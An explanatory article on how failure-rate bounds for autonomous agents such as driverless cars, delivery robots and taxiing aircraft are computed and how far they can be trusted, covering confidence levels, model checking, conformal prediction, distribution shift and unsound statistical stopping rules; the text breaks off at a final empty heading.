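# Quantitative risk bounds for autonomous agents and how much to trust them

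## What a bound on an agent's failure rate claims

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that acts on its own for long stretches, such as a delivery robot, a driverless car, or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. Its makers usually can't prove that it will never fail, so they try to show that it fails rarely enough. A risk bound is a claimed upper limit on the failure rate, which is the probability of a defined bad event per mission, mile, task or year. The bound holds only under stated assumptions.

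Engineers have long used such numbers. Standards for safety-critical systems define "safety integrity levels" that specify an acceptable probability or rate of failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes an early study that checked two airbag designs against the relevant standards. ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of automated driving functions, requires developers to justify that the expected harm will stay below a threshold set beforehand, as *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) explains.

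### Taking one bound apart

A bound on an agent's failure rate might be that, with 99.9% confidence, a car avoids a collision in at least 99% of emergency-braking scenarios. *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives nearly the same statement as an example of what its method delivers. The study tested Interfuser, a research driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. In each emergency-braking run, a car ahead braked and Interfuser had to keep clear of it.

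The event in the sentence is a collision. To measure this, Li and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the gap to another road user ever fell below 0.2 metres, which is stricter than requiring contact. Their definition is also lenient, because it doesn't count needless stops as failures if the gap stays wide enough. Interfuser, for example, sometimes halted in the middle of the road for a red light that was much too far away to matter. Li and colleagues remark that such defects make a driving system more conservative and so make it look safer.

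The unit of exposure is one braking scenario. A passenger or an insurer would rather know the rate per kilometre, which also depends on how often such scenarios occur. In a simple example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a car's sensors miss fewer than one in 1,000 stationary objects and the road has fewer than one such object per 100 km, so the car hits one less than once per 100,000 km on average. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of missions. If missions are independent, a robot with a 1% chance of failing on each has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100.

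An agent whose failure rate is at most 1%, as in the example, can still have failures that anyone can find by looking. Interfuser met the same bound in one scenario where it had to follow a pedestrian. Li and colleagues then used a search algorithm to look for failures in that scenario and found six violations of the safe distance.

A bound also applies only to one version of the system. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that when a car is validated by driving on real roads, a change to any one of most of its modules in principle means repeating the whole validation. A company that updates its software every few weeks has to either repeat the tests or justify why the old result still applies.

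The remaining part is the environment model, which consists of the bound's assumptions about the world the agent acts in. Li and colleagues used the CARLA simulator with a handful of scripted traffic situations and twelve adjustable settings, eight of them for weather and light. They drew most of the settings evenly across their ranges, so dense fog came up as often as clear air. The 99% is therefore a share of simulated settings, not of the braking manoeuvres a car would meet in a year of driving.

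A different braking system shows how much the choice of cases matters. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports simulations of a monitor that commands an emergency stop. The monitor caught 99.95% of the avoidable collisions when the car ahead braked, but 75.8% when something crossed the car's path. Pooling the two sets of runs gives about 95%, because the first set had four times as many avoidable collisions. Equal numbers would give about 88%, and neither average is much use to someone who drives mainly in city centres.

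The same issue arises when the agent is a language model and the cases are test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Both calculations use the same answers, but the margin of uncertainty is larger for the wider population. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its announcement of the work, *New Report*, that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, but not on the wider population.

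### Confidence is not the failure rate

The example has two percentages in it, and readers often run them together. The 99% concerns the car. The 99.9% concerns the test.

Suppose a car crashes in exactly 1% of scenarios. If it is tested on 688 random scenarios, it will get through all of them without crashing in about one such test in a thousand. So if a tester declares "at most 1%" only after 688 clean runs, a car that crashes slightly more often than that will wrongly pass at most about once in a thousand tests, and a worse car will pass less often. A confidence of 99.9% means only that wrong passes are this rare. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on building controllers with statistical guarantees, also states its bound using a confidence level and a failure limit. If its test ends without a counterexample, then with at least the chosen confidence, the probability of failure is at most the chosen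 limit.

For a given set of runs, a smaller bound on the failure rate comes with less confidence. The same 688 clean runs would also support a bound of 0.44% at 95% confidence. A press release could quote whichever result sounds better, so readers can learn little about how demanding the test was from a failure rate without its confidence level.

The 99.9% in a 99.9% confidence bound is how often the procedure succeeds over many uses, not the probability that this particular bound is correct. An interval already computed either contains the true value or does not. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list the same misreading of a 95% interval among the common fallacies. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* makes the same point by distinguishing a confidence procedure, which is random, from a confidence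 interval, which is fixed once the data are in.

An extreme case shows why this matters. Suppose only one in 10,000 car designs sent for testing meets the 1% standard, and the others just miss it. Around ten of the others will pass by luck, while only one design deserves to pass. Most passes will therefore be wrong, even though each comes with 99.9% confidence. Calculating the probability that a given car meets the standard also requires an assumption about how common good cars were before the test, which statisticians call a prior distribution.

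The stated confidence level can also be wrong because of the software used to compute the bound. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many tools use statistical shortcuts that give incorrect results more often than the tools' stated confidence level allows.

### Chance, scarce data and model error

Even a well-built car sometimes crashes by chance, such as when it hits a patch of ice or a cyclist swerves. Engineers call this kind of chance aleatory uncertainty, and more knowledge of the system does not reduce it. A bound on the failure rate already includes it, because the rate measures how often chance leads to failure.

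Scarce data is a different problem, since the true failure rate may be definite but the tester has too few runs to estimate it precisely. Li and colleagues needed more than two minutes for each run and, on average, about 390 hours of sampling per scenario. The braking monitor is a starker example. Its lead-braking simulations included only 18 runs in which no braking was needed and no collision followed, and the monitor commanded a stop in four of them. That is a false-alarm rate of 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 48%.

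Model error occurs when the environment model differs from the real world in a way that changes the agent's failure rate. For example, simulated tyres may grip better than real ones, or the model may leave out the possibility of a lorry shedding its load. Such errors can make a bound too high or too low, but a bound that is too low is more dangerous.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes similar distinctions in its guidance NUREG-1855 (2017). It treats the random failure of pumps and valves as aleatory and divides gaps in knowledge into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty comes from estimating failure rates from few events. Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree on how to represent something, such as the seals of a coolant pump after cooling is lost. Completeness uncertainty covers contributors to risk that the analysis leaves out, including ones nobody has recognised.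 "Model error" here covers the last two. The boundary between model error and scarce data is not perfectly sharp, as the NRC concedes for parameter and model uncertainty, but analysts handle them differently in practice. They can carry parameter uncertainty through the calculation as a probability distribution. They usually handle model error by choosing one model, testing how much the answer changes under other assumptions, and relying on safety margins for whatever they have not thought of.

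A confidence level accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from limited data. A million more runs in CARLA would show very precisely how often Interfuser fails in CARLA, but not whether CARLA's fog and brakes resemble real ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be applied directly to real-world settings. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also question the realism of simulators in general and of closed test tracks. Greenland and colleagues point out that the 95% in a 95% interval holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct, and that many of those assumptions go unmentioned.

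### Three ways of getting the number

Probabilistic model checking calculates the failure rate from a mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings. The environment model is usually a Markov model, which lists the possible situations and the probability of moving from each one to the next. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six squares, one of them a hazard. When the robot tries to go east from one square, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. Such probabilities represent the effects of people in the way, noisy sensors and faulty hardware. A program then computes, for instance, the best chance the robot has of reaching its goal without entering the hazard. The result needs no confidence level because it is computed without sampling. But if an engineer estimated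 the 0.6 from only forty trials, that estimate is uncertain, and the final figure doesn't show it.

Statistical model checking estimates the failure rate by running a model or system many times at random and counting the failures. It suits problems that are too large or irregular to calculate, and unlike a calculation, it always comes with a confidence level. The environment model is the simulator and the distribution from which the testers draw their cases or, if they run the real machine, the set of test conditions they chose. The tests of Interfuser use this kind of sampling.

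Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a margin for new ones. For example, a car's prediction of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds is always somewhat off. Engineers collect such errors in a calibration set and use them to choose a margin that a new error will stay within at a chosen rate, say 95% of the time. The car then leaves that much extra room. The method needs no assumptions about how the predictor works or about the underlying distribution, which Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, count among its main attractions for systems that contain neural networks. They call the chosen rate a confidence, but it is the rate at which new errors stay within the margin, averaged over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, and so differs from a confidence level in the sense above.

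In this case, the calibration set is the environment model, and using it to represent the world relies on the assumption that old and new cases are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable when their order carries no information, so the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since each card dealt changes what is left. Successive frames of one video are generally not exchangeable, because a pedestrian's position in one frame largely predicts their position in the next.

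A distribution shift is a change between the cases behind a bound and the cases met in use. It breaks exchangeability, can also invalidate a simulated or calculated bound, and is one of the most common forms of model error. Even a small shift can matter. In one of the pedestrian-crossing scenarios, Li and colleagues found that Interfuser was more likely to violate the safe distance in thin fog than in thick fog, perhaps because it drives more cautiously when visibility is lower. The same car in the same simulator would therefore fail more often in a town with mostly clear air than in an even mix of fog densities. Agents can also cause a shift themselves, for example if pedestrians learn that driverless cars always yield and start to step out in front of them. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) lists feedback and distribution shift among the uncertainties of deployed systems, and states that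 only some of the uncertainties it lists can be written as a probability.

### Questions to put to any bound

1. What event? The definition should let an outsider decide from the logs whether it happened.
2. Per what? A rate per scenario or per task also needs an estimate of how often that unit comes round.
3. Over which cases? This means where the cases came from and in what proportions.
4. For which version? The answer should name the software and hardware, and the changes after which someone must test again.
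5. With what confidence? It helps to know the number of runs as well, and whether the testers fixed it before they saw any results.
6. What would show the model wrong? The best answer is an observation named in advance. For a simulated bound of 1%, five failures in the first hundred runs on a test track would do, since a car that really fails 1% of the time produces that many in only about one such trial in 300.

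## Calculating the failure probability from a model

Computer scientists worked out the basic theory of probabilistic model checking in the 1980s, and engineers have since applied it to pacemakers, computer security and robots, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues recount. To use it, an engineer lists the states the system can be in, assigns a probability to each move between states, writes the event of interest in a formal language, and has a program solve the resulting equations. The first two steps produce the environment model, and any mistake in them carries over into the result.

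### A delivery robot with three states

The simplest Markov model is a discrete-time Markov chain. It has a set of states, the probabilities of moving between them in one time step, a starting state, and labels, such as "unsafe", that mark some of the states. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state, not on how the system got there, so if a robot's camera gets dirtier during the day and this matters for safety, the state has to include how dirty the camera is.

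Suppose a delivery robot can be moving, collided or arrived. At each step a moving robot keeps moving with probability 0.98, collides with probability 0.000001 and otherwise arrives. A mission ends when the robot collides or arrives.

The engineer writes the question in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In PRISM, a widely used model checker, the query for the probability of eventually reaching the unsafe state is P=? [ F collided ], where F means "eventually". Other symbols mean "always" and "until", so the engineer can also ask how likely the robot is to avoid a hazard until it reaches its goal. The engineer can add a deadline in steps, or replace "=?" with a limit such as "<0.01" to get a yes-or-no answer.

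To answer the question, let x be the probability that a moving robot eventually collides. After one step, the robot is either still moving, with the same probability x ahead of it, or it has collided, or it has arrived safely. So

x = 0.98x + 0.000001 × 1 + 0.019999 × 0,

which gives x = 0.000001 / 0.02 = 0.00005, or one collision in 20,000 missions. A larger model has one such equation for each state, and the program solves them together.

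Automating this calculation prevents some mistakes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study of circuits that use many unreliable copies of a component to get a reliable result. When researchers analysed the design with PRISM, they found an error in an earlier analysis done by hand. The error had made estimates of the circuits' reliability too high in some cases and too low in others.

Parametric model checking does the same calculation with variables in place of numbers. If the robot keeps moving with probability m and collides with probability c at each step, its collision probability per mission is c / (1 − m). Raising m from 0.98 to 0.99 while c stays the same doubles this probability, because the average mission lasts twice as long.

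To use the formula, the engineer still needs a value for c. Showing with 95% confidence that c is at most one in a million would take about three million steps without a collision, or 60,000 missions at 50 steps each. But that many missions without a collision would support the bound of 0.00005 per mission directly, without a model. A model reduces the testing needed only when the engineer can measure parts of the problem separately, such as how often obstacles appear and how often the sensors miss one, and can justify how the model combines them.

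### The glass door

Now suppose that 0.1% of missions pass a glass door, which the robot's sensors often fail to detect, and that the robot collides with the door in half of those missions. The engineer didn't know about the door, so the model has no state for it. The true collision probability is

0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.00055,

or one collision in about 1,800 missions. This is eleven times the computed figure, although every number in the original model was correct for the missions it described.

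A field trial could easily miss the problem. In 1,000 missions, the robot has a 37% chance of never encountering the door and a 58% chance of finishing without a collision. Its logs would also match the model's predictions, because the robot behaves exactly as predicted on the 99.9% of missions that don't involve the door.

### Robots that choose their actions

Engineers model an agent that chooses its actions as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists one or more actions for each state and gives the probabilities of the next states after each action. A rule for choosing actions is called a strategy or policy. Once the strategy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which has no choices in it.

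Suppose the delivery robot can also drive slowly. At each slow step, it keeps moving with probability 0.99 and collides with probability 0.0000004. This makes a collision 60% less likely at each step, but the trip takes twice as long, so the probability of a collision per mission falls only from 0.00005 to 0.00004. These are the highest and lowest probabilities that any strategy can produce, including one that switches between speeds.

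Whether to use the minimum or the maximum as a bound depends on who makes the choice. If the designers control the speed, they can use the minimum and install the strategy that achieves it. If the speed depends on something outside their control, such as an operator or another company's software, they need the maximum. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe both uses, along with stochastic games for problems in which the designers control one party's choices but not another's.

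An ordinary MDP assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, but robots often don't. In a six-square grid example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the robot can't tell two of the squares apart. A strategy that looks only at the current sensor reading then has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A strategy with memory does better because the robot can go east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the right square, and then turn south. No algorithm can answer every question of this kind for partially observable models, so tools compute a lower and an upper bound instead. An engineer who uses an ordinary MDP for a robot with poor sensors may get a success probability that the robot can't achieve.

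PRISM handles all these kinds of model. Storm, another model checker, handles Markov chains and both kinds of decision process, and can read models written in PRISM's language.

*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) used MDPs to plan the work of robots in offices, a care home and other buildings for up to four months. The software learned from experience how likely the robot was to get from one place to the next at a given time of day, and how long it would take. One task was to carry objects between people in an innovation centre in Milton Keynes. The map had 94 locations and four doors that someone had to hold open for the robot. The model had 10,976 states, and the software took less than seven seconds to build it, solve it and turn the solution into a plan the robot could carry out.

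In a simulated building with six rooms, the robot had to visit three of them without entering a spot it should keep clear, for example because of a fire exit. The direct route had a 20% chance of taking the robot into that spot, so the computed strategy took a detour. The robot would then succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, because each of the three doors was open with probability 0.9 and the model treated them as independent. If a caretaker always locked or unlocked all three together, the probability of success would be 0.9.

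Lacerda and colleagues evaluated the size of their models and the time needed to solve them, but did not compare predicted success rates with those the robots achieved. Parker (2019), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Safety and Performance Guarantees*, mentions hundreds of hours of autonomous operation by such robots. This operating record is good evidence that planning with these models is practical, but not that robots succeed in 95 out of 100 missions when the predicted probability of success is 0.95.

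In the study, each extra room adds a door whose condition the model must track, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rooms. A modeller who wants an answer in seconds therefore can't include everything that might matter.

### When the program stops too early

Model checkers often don't solve the equations directly, because this takes too long for large models. The most common alternative is value iteration. The program first sets every unknown probability to zero, then repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand side of the equations to get better estimates. For the delivery robot at normal speed, the first round gives 0.000001 and the second gives 0.00000198. After many more rounds, the value approaches 0.00005.

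A standard rule is to stop the program once a round changes the value by less than some small amount, such as 0.000001. In this example the second round adds only 0.00000098, so the program would stop there and report a collision probability of 0.00000198, when the correct probability is 25 times as high.

Measuring the change as a fraction of the current value works better here. With a limit of one part in a million, the program runs for about 490 rounds and ends within 0.005% of the correct answer. But this rule also fails when the process is slow enough, because a small change between rounds may mean only that the calculation is progressing slowly. If a mission lasted ten million steps on average, the program would stop at about one-eleventh of the correct value. Since the values start at zero and rise, stopping early underestimates the failure probability and makes the agent look safer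 than it is.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that researchers have fixed this with variants of value iteration that guarantee the accuracy of the result. One variant, interval iteration, calculates a second set of values that start at one and fall. The correct answer always lies between the two sets, and the program stops only when they are close enough. For the delivery robot, they come within 0.000001 of each other after 684 rounds.

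Before computing the falling values, the program must find the states from which a collision is impossible, such as "arrived", and set their values to zero. In an MDP it must also merge groups of states in which the agent could circle forever, because the values there could otherwise stay too high. PRISM also has an exact mode, which avoids rounding errors but suits smaller models. Anyone who receives a computed bound can ask which method produced it and with what tolerance.

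### Learning the probabilities from data

Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from records of what the system did, and researchers now do the same with the logged actions of language-model agents. Dangerous transitions are rare, so the records contain few or no examples from which to estimate their probabilities.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) proposes estimating the probabilities of a model's more common transitions from a range of prior guesses instead of a single one. It applies this method to an underwater vehicle that looks for a panel of valves and turns them. The vehicle's Markov chain has six states in three layers: normal operation, unsafe conditions such as muddy water, and outcomes that include catastrophic failure. For example, the paper takes the probability of getting out of muddy water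 in one step to be between 0.1 and 0.4, and gives this guess the weight of 100 to 300 observations. Combining the whole range with the data gives a lower and an upper estimate.

Catastrophic failures need a different method. Engineers normally redesign the vehicle after one, which makes the old data obsolete, so the data for the current version contain none. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask how confident the engineers were beforehand that the failure was impossible, and then assume the worst about everything else. If the engineers were 90% confident and then saw 1,000 moves out of the unsafe state without a catastrophe, the expected probability of catastrophe per move is at most about 0.00004. If they were only 50% confident, the limit is nine times as high. The result depends heavily on a judgement that engineers can't check against the data.

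Zhao and colleagues tested their approach on simulated missions, using probabilities based on information from PANDORA, an underwater-robotics project. After 49 missions, they calculated a probability between 0.000796 and 0.00155 that the next mission would end in catastrophic failure, and between 0.857 and 0.961 that it would succeed.

Because the missions were simulated, the true transition probabilities are known. The estimate for the catastrophic transition was 0.000032, about three times the true value of 0.00001, so it was conservative, as intended. Most of the other ranges contained the true value, but one ran from 0.0014 to 0.0032 when the true value was 0.001. These ranges show how much the estimates depend on the prior guess. They are not confidence intervals, and an unlucky sample can put the true value outside them.

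The vehicle can also update the estimates during a mission. The lower and upper estimates normally move closer together as data come in, but they move apart if the data conflict with the prior guesses. Zhao and colleagues argue that a widening gap could warn of unfamiliar conditions. For example, if the sensors failed to recognise muddy water, the vehicle would keep searching at the wrong speed and find nothing, and several estimates would show this conflict at once. They didn't report testing this case. The warning would also be of little use with the glass door, since nothing unusual happens until the robot reaches it.

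Cameras are even harder to model. Probabilistic model checking needs an explicit model with few dimensions, but a camera produces images with thousands of pixels, as *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by replacing the camera and the neural network that processes its images with a table of error rates.

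TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing neural network that estimates, from a picture of an airport taxiway, how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. It was tested on 11,108 images with known answers. In 7,035 of them the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead. The network got 4,748 of these right, but took 2,139 to be turned one way and 148 the other. The Markov chain therefore gives these three outcomes probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

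At each step of the model, the aircraft has a true position, the table supplies the network's estimate of it, and the controller steers according to that estimate. PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns by more than 35 degrees. It can do this for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes the images are independent and representative, with no distribution shift. The model also draws a new error at each step, independently of the previous one. In practice, low sun may cause the same error in consecutive frames. Repeated errors in one direction can push an aircraft off the taxiway, while independent errors partly cancel out.

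The same issue affects an added safeguard, which rejects images that produce network activity patterns linked to errors. After each rejection, the system takes another picture. About 82% of the images passed this check, and the network's accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. The system gives up only after ten rejections in a row. The model gives this a very low probability because it assigns each new picture the same 82% chance of passing, even after a rejection, but with a dirty lens all ten might fail.

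### What intervals can and cannot cover

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) returned to TaxiNet and separated the bright images from the dark ones. The network's heading estimate was correct for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They made a separate error table for each kind of light and calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline during two periods of 20 steps each. They assumed a probability of at least 90% that the aircraft started on the centreline and pointing straight, and took the worst case for the remaining probability.

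| Light in the two periods | Probability of error, from Watson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled in one table | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and little more than half the correct figure for one that taxis only in the dark. The model's states did not include light, and the problem became visible only when Watson and colleagues added it.

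They also offer a rule for when nobody knows in advance what order the conditions will come in. An engineer finds a set of starting situations from which the probability of error in any one period is at most some number, and shows that the aircraft will still be in that set after each period without an error. If the number is 5%, the probability of an error in ten periods is at most 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This bound holds for any order or mixture of the listed conditions, but an expert has to supply the list. If the only tables are for bright light and dark, the bound doesn't cover snow.

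When a model has the right states but its transition probabilities are uncertain, engineers can use an interval Markov model, which gives a range for each probability. The program then finds the worst result that any values in those ranges can produce. Robust Markov models allow more complicated sets of possible values, for example when the uncertainties in two probabilities are related.

For the delivery robot, suppose the chance of continuing at each step is between 0.97 and 0.985 and the chance of colliding is between 0.0000005 and 0.000002. The collision probability per mission is then between about 0.000017 and 0.00013. This range reflects the uncertainty better than the single figure of 0.00005, but the true probability with the glass door is still four times the upper end. If the engineer widened only the range for the per-step collision probability, it would have to include a value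 eleven times the original estimate to cover the true figure, and the engineer would have no reason to go that high without knowing about the door.

The ranges usually come from limited data, so the result also has a confidence level. If a model contains ten ranges, each with 99% confidence, we can be at least 90% confident that all ten are correct. Calculating such results can be slow. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program that turns the counts in their error table into a confidence interval for the final probability, but it couldn't handle more than four steps within two hours.

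Intervals can, however, cover an event that the modeller listed but never observed. In the taxiing data, the network never mistook a turn in one particular direction for a turn in the other in 2,101 images. The simplest estimate of the probability of this mistake is zero, but the data are compatible with a rate of up to 0.14% at 95% confidence, which an interval model can include. Păsăreanu and colleagues left such unobserved transitions out of their main interval calculations because including them slowed the program. In a three-step case where they could run the calculation with and without them, including them made very little difference.

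An engineer can't put an interval around the probability of a transition to a state that isn't in the model. They can add a state called "something else" and connect it to a collision, but must then choose the probability of reaching it. If 0.1% of missions end up there and half of those end in a collision, the model gives the correct failure probability for the delivery robot, 0.00055. With 0.01% instead, it gives only 0.0001. The engineer can't tell which is better from records of missions in which the robot never encountered a glass door, so they have to judge how likely the model is to be wrong. Some Bayesian methods try to make that judgement explicit.

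The best chance of finding a missing state is therefore before the calculation starts. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving the unsafe and failed states from established safety methods, such as fault trees, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to its possible causes. They also name an incomplete safety analysis as a possible weakness of their approach.

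## Estimating the failure rate from repeated runs

Many systems are too large for the calculations described so far. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2010) puts the usual limit for numerical methods at 10 to 100 million states, and a controller that works with continuous quantities such as speed has infinitely many. Statistical model checking needs only a way to run the system or a simulation of it. A program checks each random run against a property written in temporal logic. The property needs a time limit, as in "no collision within 300 seconds", so that every run either passes or fails.

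Each run is like a toss of a biased coin, as long as the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Testers can easily produce runs that aren't independent. Suppose they make 1,000 runs by varying each of 50 recorded traffic scenes in 20 small ways. If the variations of a scene nearly always pass or fail together, the 1,000 runs provide little more information than 50 independent runs would.

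### From a count of failures to an interval

Suppose a car fails in 3 of 1,000 independent runs. The best single estimate of its failure rate is 0.3%, but a car with a somewhat higher or lower rate could easily have produced the same count. Budde and colleagues describe two intervals that correctly account for this uncertainty.

The Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the observed failure rate is likely to be from the true one. In n runs, the chance that they differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the allowed chance of error, δ, gives the number of runs:

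n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445 runs, and halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The margin doesn't depend on how many failures occurred, so with 1,000 runs it is always 4.3 percentage points. The car's interval is therefore zero to 4.6%, which is correct but too wide to be of much use for a system that rarely fails.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated from the exact probability of each possible number of failures. Its upper end is the failure rate at which 3 or fewer failures in 1,000 runs would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower end is the rate at which 3 or more would have that probability. For the car, the interval goes from 0.06% to 0.87%. Achieving a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence never takes more than 9,701 runs, and takes far fewer if the failure rate is close to zero. Budde and colleagues recommend this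 interval for estimating probabilities and advise against Okamoto's.

### When nothing fails

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

So 300 clean runs support a bound of 1% on the failure rate, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million clean runs, as with the delivery robot's steps. A tester who wants to allow for one failure and still support the one-in-a-million bound has to plan 4.7 million runs, or 6.3 million to allow for two.

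When none of n runs fails, the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 3.7/n. This is higher than the one-sided 95% bound of about 3/n because the two-sided interval allows half of the 5% error probability for the lower end, even though a lower end of zero can't be wrong.

A system can complete many runs without failing and still have a substantial failure rate. Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*, simulated three vehicles that automatically followed a leader. The vehicles had no collisions in 138 runs of 300 seconds each on dry asphalt. From these runs, the tool UPPAAL SMC calculated with 97% confidence that at least 97% of such runs are free of collisions. The record is therefore compatible with a collision in one run in 33, or about one every three hours of driving.

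The result also applies only to dry asphalt. With a desired gap of 15 metres and the same limit on engine torque, the platoon avoided collisions in all 138 runs on asphalt but in only 459 of 1,271 runs on ice.

### Intervals that are wrong too often

Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if the probability that its interval contains the true value is at least the confidence level, whatever the true value is. Some common methods reach that level only on average over all possible failure rates. Their intervals can contain the true value more often than required for a system that fails half the time, but less often than required for one that fails once in 1,000 runs.

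The Wald interval, which appears in most introductory textbooks, is an example. It takes the observed failure rate p̂ and, for 95% confidence, adds and subtracts

1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When no run fails, p̂ and the margin are both zero, so the interval contains only zero. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so its 95% interval contains the true failure rate only about 63% of the time.

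Similar problems arise when estimating an average, such as expected harm, instead of a probability. In one example from Budde and colleagues, an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 dominates the average. A standard 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance of seeing the rare outcome at least once in those runs. No method can guarantee a correct interval for an average unless the user can bound the size of a single result or knows something else about the system's structure.

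### Stopping when the result looks good

A confidence interval is no longer valid if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop. Suppose a system fails on average once in a million runs, and a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that it fails no more often than that. The tester plans three million runs and will pass the system if none fail. If one fails, the tester continues to 4.7 million runs and passes the system if there are no more failures. If there is a second failure, the tester continues to 6.3 million and passes the system if there are still only two. Each plan on its own has a 5% chance of passing this system, but together they pass it 9.4% of the time.

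Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that if a tester can continue for as long as necessary, this mistake can, under some stopping rules, produce an interval that excludes the true value with probability one. They found it in six of seven earlier approaches to learning Markov decision processes from samples, where it invalidates the proofs of correctness.

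Many tools stop testing once the confidence interval for the failure rate is narrow enough. Its width depends on the observed rate, so a lucky series of passes narrows the interval and ends the test early. Even Clopper-Pearson intervals are unsound if the tool recomputes them after every run and uses this stopping rule.

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods that eleven tools use to estimate probabilities. Some let the user fix the number of runs, some the margin of error, and most offer both options.

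| Tool | User fixes the number of runs | User fixes the margin |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Sound | Not offered |
| COSMOS | Sound | Unsound |
| FIG | Unsound | Unsound |
| HYPEG | Not offered | Unsound |
| MODES (earlier version) | Sound | Unproven |
| MultiVeSta | Not offered | Unsound |
| Plasma Lab | Sound | Sound |
| PRISM | Unsound | Unsound |
| SBIP | Unsound | Sound |
| SMC Storm | Not offered | Unproven |
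| UPPAAL SMC | Sound | Unsound |

The two "unproven" entries use a method that gives correct results in tests but lacks a complete proof. The PRISM entries cover its simulation mode, not the calculations in the previous section. Budde and colleagues have since changed the defaults in MODES to sound methods.

The errors also occur in practice. Budde and colleagues took 44 benchmark problems about averages and repeated each analysis 5,000 times. Stopping once the interval reached a chosen width gave significantly too many wrong intervals on 16 of the 44 problems. In the worst case, the "95%" interval was correct only 72% of the time.

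The simplest remedy is to calculate the number of runs in advance from the worst case, such as the 9,701 above. A tester who wants to check the results before the end can divide up the allowed error, for example by assigning half to the first look, a quarter to the second, and so on. To test only whether the rate is above or below a limit, the tester can also use the sequential probability ratio test. It can stop early when the evidence is clear, but the tester has to accept wrong answers when the true rate is very close to the limit.

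Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value. On average, their tool needed one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best tool.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that a system's failure rate is at least one in a million runs. Before each run, the gambler stakes some money on a pass, at odds that would be fair if the system failed at exactly that rate. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 times the starting money. So if the money grows 20-fold, the tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence and stop.

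A gambler who stakes everything on each run reaches the target after three million clean runs but loses it all at the first failure. One who always stakes half needs six million clean runs, plus 1.4 million more for each failure. Being free to stop at any time therefore usually requires extra runs. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a betting method of this kind to test robot controllers, and its guarantee holds whatever stopping rule the tester uses.

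### How many miles of driving

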